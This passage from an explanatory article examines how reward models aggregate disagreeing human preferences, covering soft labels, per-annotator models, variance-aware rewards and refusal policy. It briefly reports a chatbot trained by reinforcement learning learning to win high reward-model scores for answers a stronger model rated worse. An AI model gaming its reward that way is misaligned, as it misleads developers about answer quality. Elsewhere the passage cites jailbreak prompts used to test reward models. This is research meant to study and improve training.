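| Readers who slightly prefer medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 42% | 67% | 42% |

The medium summary beats each of the others by two votes to one, because every type ranks it first or second. The reward model therefore scores it 0.69 higher than the others, since σ(0.69) is two-thirds. Yet it has the lowest average utility, because nobody likes it very much. If readers instead vote randomly according to the Bradley–Terry model, the medium summary still wins, but with only 50.3% of the votes against each of the others.

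A vote doesn't record how much the voter cares, so votes aren't enough to work out average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Some students need to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for people on low incomes, while a better-off majority would rather see something else. Suppose 20% of students value the information at 10 points and the other 80% lose 1 point each when it is included. Including it gains an average of 1.2 points per student but wins only 20% of the votes. If the first group valued it at only 2 points, including it would lose an average of 0.4 points per student, but the votes would be the same.

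Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of responses by average utility from comparisons made by people with different tastes, however many comparisons there are. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to people who choose with some randomness. The order learned from comparisons does match the order by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, and if that distribution meets a mild condition on its shape. Differences in taste rarely meet these conditions, because they usually concern some features of a response and not others.

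A Borda count isn't necessarily the wrong goal. It gives very strong preferences less influence than average utility does, which is bad for the students who need the grant. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

The ranking also depends on which responses people compare. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising one response's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two ranks higher. They also estimated utilities from the answers to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions and the winner for 136.

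Upweighting some pairs also changes the mix of comparisons a reward model trains on. If tastes differ, this can change which response the model ranks first, even when every label is sincere. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each response any score. Preference datasets often have only two responses per prompt, so a real model must generalize from other prompts, which makes the effect harder to predict.

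### Two sets of instructions in one dataset

Annotators labeled one half of HH-RLHF for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. When a reward model is trained on both halves, its input doesn't include which standard they used, so the standard is a known hidden context.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this effect using jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. They counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and measured accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

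| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution of rewards, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same model, judged by its pessimistic estimate | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last two rows predicts a range of possible rewards for each answer. Its pessimistic estimate is the value the reward has a 1% chance of falling below. A harmful answer that follows instructions well looks good by one standard and terrible by the other, so its range is wide and its pessimistic estimate is low.

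This worked much better than the standard model trained on both halves. But the same pessimism would penalize any answer that some people love and others dislike, such as a very short one, so it suits disputes about safety better than disputes about style.

### Majority labels, soft labels and individual annotators

Developers who have several votes per pair can use them in at least four ways:

| Method | What the model learns | What it needs |
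|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Which response won | The winning response |
| Soft label | What share of people chose each response | The number of votes for each |
| Per-annotator model | How each annotator would vote | The identity of each voter |
| Variance-aware reward model | An average reward and a spread for each response | Several votes, and ideally a rating of each response |

Training on a soft label is the same as training on all the votes, as in the 60–40 example. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that drawing one vote at random for each example gives the same expected loss. They compared soft labels with individual votes on CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs with many human labels each. With only ten votes per photograph, cycling through the votes gave a test loss of 0.54, compared with 0.58 for soft labels. With all the votes, the results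 were about equal.

A dataset like HH-RLHF, with one vote per pair, gives the model the same target on average, but its votes never change. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept each randomly drawn vote fixed for 50 passes through the data before drawing another, the loss rose from 0.50 to 0.67. A model that sees the same vote repeatedly can memorise it instead of learning how people's votes split. This is another reason not to repeat contested pairs many times when each has only one vote.

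The case for soft labels is strongest when the aim is to predict how people will vote. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, argue that when people legitimately disagree, their vote shares are the correct target and not a noisy estimate of a single answer. In their tests, soft labels raised accuracy from 51.8% with majority labels to 55.3% on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but made no significant difference on judging politeness or classifying ambiguous photographs.

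Singh and colleagues also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities and the annotators' vote shares, which is zero when the two match. Soft labels reduced it by 13%, 16% and 32% on the three tasks. The paper gives the average reduction as 32%, but these three figures average about 20%.

Soft labels can make predictions worse on easy cases, and an average over all cases can hide this. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) had native speakers of three Arabic dialects judge whether 6,731 YouTube comments were sexist. Three people labelled each comment, and they disagreed on 34% of the comments. The researchers then trained two language models in four settings, one for each dialect and one for all three together. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' judgments on contested comments in seven of the eight combinations of model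 and setting, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six.

We should expect this if the model can't tell which comments people will dispute. Suppose half the comments are unanimously sexist, the other half split two to one, and the model can't tell them apart. With soft labels, the best prediction for every comment is 83%, which is 17 points off on both kinds. With majority labels, the model predicts 100%, which is right on the unanimous comments and 33 points off on the others. The models did have trouble telling the two kinds apart. Their AUROCs for detecting contested comments were at most 0.67, compared with about 0.60 for a method that only counted words.

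Soft labels may have the same drawback in preference training. A reward model trained on all the votes will estimate the reward gap more accurately when annotators disagree about length, but it may also predict with less confidence that a correct sum beats a garbled one. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar loss of confidence on MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed.

Per-annotator models keep information about who disagreed. They usually share one network and have a separate output for each person. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's experiments, their predictions came closest to the annotators' vote shares on average, though few of the individual comparisons with other methods showed a clear difference.

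The result depends on how developers combine the outputs. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained three models to classify posts as hateful, offensive or normal. They averaged the per-annotator model's 106 outputs to get one prediction.

| Training method | Accuracy on agreed posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Confidence in its errors between hateful and offensive |
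|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71% |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 65% |
| Per-annotator outputs, averaged | 82.6% | 54.5% | 50% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the problem is in the annotation and that none of these training methods can fix it. The accuracy figures are weak evidence for that, because a disputed post has no single right answer. The drop in confidence matters more, because a model that is unsure about a disputed post can pass it to a person. Muhumuza and colleagues also acknowledge that averaging the outputs can erase minority views that the separate outputs captured.

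### What a variance-aware model can and can't learn

Pairwise votes alone can't teach a reward model to predict both a mean and a spread, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. If two responses differ by 1 point on average and the difference has a standard deviation of 2, the better one wins 69% of the time. It wins just as often if the average difference is 10 and the standard deviation is 20, so the votes can't distinguish the two cases.

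They fix the scale by also asking whether each response passes two quality thresholds, one low and one high, which they call anchors. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and +1. If 84% of people think a response passes the low one and 16% think it passes the high one, the response's rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2, so people disagree more about that response.

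Fang and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on several datasets with split votes. These are the RewardBench accuracies for two of them:

| Method | MultiPref | HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 75.9% | 77.7% |
| Soft labels | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| Mean and variance, no anchors | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| Mean and variance, with anchors | 78.4% to 82.1% | 79.9% to 83.8% |

Without anchors, predicting a variance made little difference. The anchors helped a lot, but they didn't come from the annotators. The researchers had another reward model or an AI judge rate each response, then turned the ratings into threshold labels. Some of the gain may therefore come from the information these ratings add about response quality rather than from representing disagreement.

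On RewardBench, soft labels beat majority labels for one dataset and lost for the other, so neither was clearly better. They differed more when Fang and colleagues used the MultiPref reward models to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning. With majority labels, the chatbot soon learned to get high scores for answers that a stronger reward model rated as worse. The soft-label model was less prone to this. That fits the 60–40 example, where a majority label rewards the model for becoming more and more certain that one response is better, even though 40% of people preferred the other.

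### Whose judgement disappears?

Many developers avoid these problems by dropping the contested pairs. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues had to restore them for their study. Dropping a pair isn't neutral, even though it removes the majority's votes along with the minority's, because users will still ask the same kinds of question and the model will answer them with whatever it learned from other pairs. If most of the pairs annotators agree on favour long answers, the model will give long answers to people who dislike them.

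There is a serious argument in favour of dropping disagreements, however. Shirali and colleagues consider a dataset in which one person of each type votes on every pair, and all types are equally common. They prove that keeping only the unanimous votes recovers average utility. For two types whose utilities for A and B differ by d₁ and d₂, the odds that a unanimous vote favours A are

[σ(d₁) · σ(d₂)] / [σ(−d₁) · σ(−d₂)] = e^(d₁ + d₂).

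The exponent is the sum of the two differences, so dividing it by the number of types gives the average. In the summary example, with Bradley–Terry randomness, all three readers choose the medium summary over the short one 2.5% of the time and the short one over the medium 6.9%. The short summary therefore wins 73% of the unanimous votes, in line with its higher average utility. It narrowly loses when we count every vote.

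Shirali and colleagues also prove that with more than three types, any method of this kind that trains the language model directly can reliably find the best average only by ignoring the pairs on which types disagree. In the summary example, that means discarding 91% of the data. To avoid this, they suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the scores and using the averages to relabel the pairs.

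The result doesn't justify the usual practice of deleting contested pairs, because it requires one voter of every type and some randomness in how people vote. If readers who like detail always choose the longer summary and readers who like brevity always choose the shorter one, they never agree, and no pairs remain to learn from. Three similar annotators can also agree on something that most users would reject.

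Who counts as the minority depends on who is on the panel. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's study, each dialect had two male annotators and one female annotator, so if a comment divided them by gender, the majority label would be the men's. The Moroccan annotators also had different thresholds, with the strictest calling 55% of comments sexist and the most lenient 33%.

A developer who replaces the panel with an AI annotator still chooses one side of the dispute, perhaps without noticing. On the Moroccan test comments, GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with two of the annotators 83% to 85% of the time and with the third 73% of the time. It also labelled some religious advice about modesty as sexist when all three annotators had said it wasn't.

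*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) argues that averaging over people with different preferences gives inaccurate rewards and serves some groups badly. It proposes learning each user's preferences instead. This makes sense for length, format and tone, because giving one person a short reply doesn't affect anyone else.

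### Safety and refusals need a deliberate policy

Personalisation works less well when the dispute is about what a model should refuse to do. Suppose 60% of annotators want the model to answer a kind of risky request and 40% want it to refuse. An accurate reward model would slightly favour answering, and training would turn that slight preference into answering almost every time. If 60% favoured refusal for a different wording of the same request, the model would almost always refuse. Its behaviour would depend on small differences in wording and on who happened to label each example, without anyone having chosen that result.

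A developer can instead add a rule to the guidelines and relabel the pairs to match. Zhang and colleagues mention two rules: refuse if any users think the model should, and ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. Shirali and colleagues also accept that a single policy may be preferable where a widely shared idea of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. Once the labels follow a clear rule, an answer that breaks it is an error, and extra weight on hard pairs no longer amplifies a dispute among annotators.

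Such a policy still overrules some people, but users can read it and object to it, and the developer can change it without guessing which annotators produced the old behaviour. Who writes the policy also matters. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that choices about labels and training objectives are collective decisions that a small number of people now usually make. They want the people affected to have a say, directly or through organisations that represent them.

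Developers would also have to change how they test their models. In contested MultiPref pairs where one response complied and the other refused, Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge preferred the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Among the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI judge, they found 21 cases where some models complied and others refused, and the judge favoured compliance in all of them. Models that asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request lost in five of six cases. A model that consistently follows a cautious policy will therefore get a lower win rate, even if it does exactly what its developer intended.
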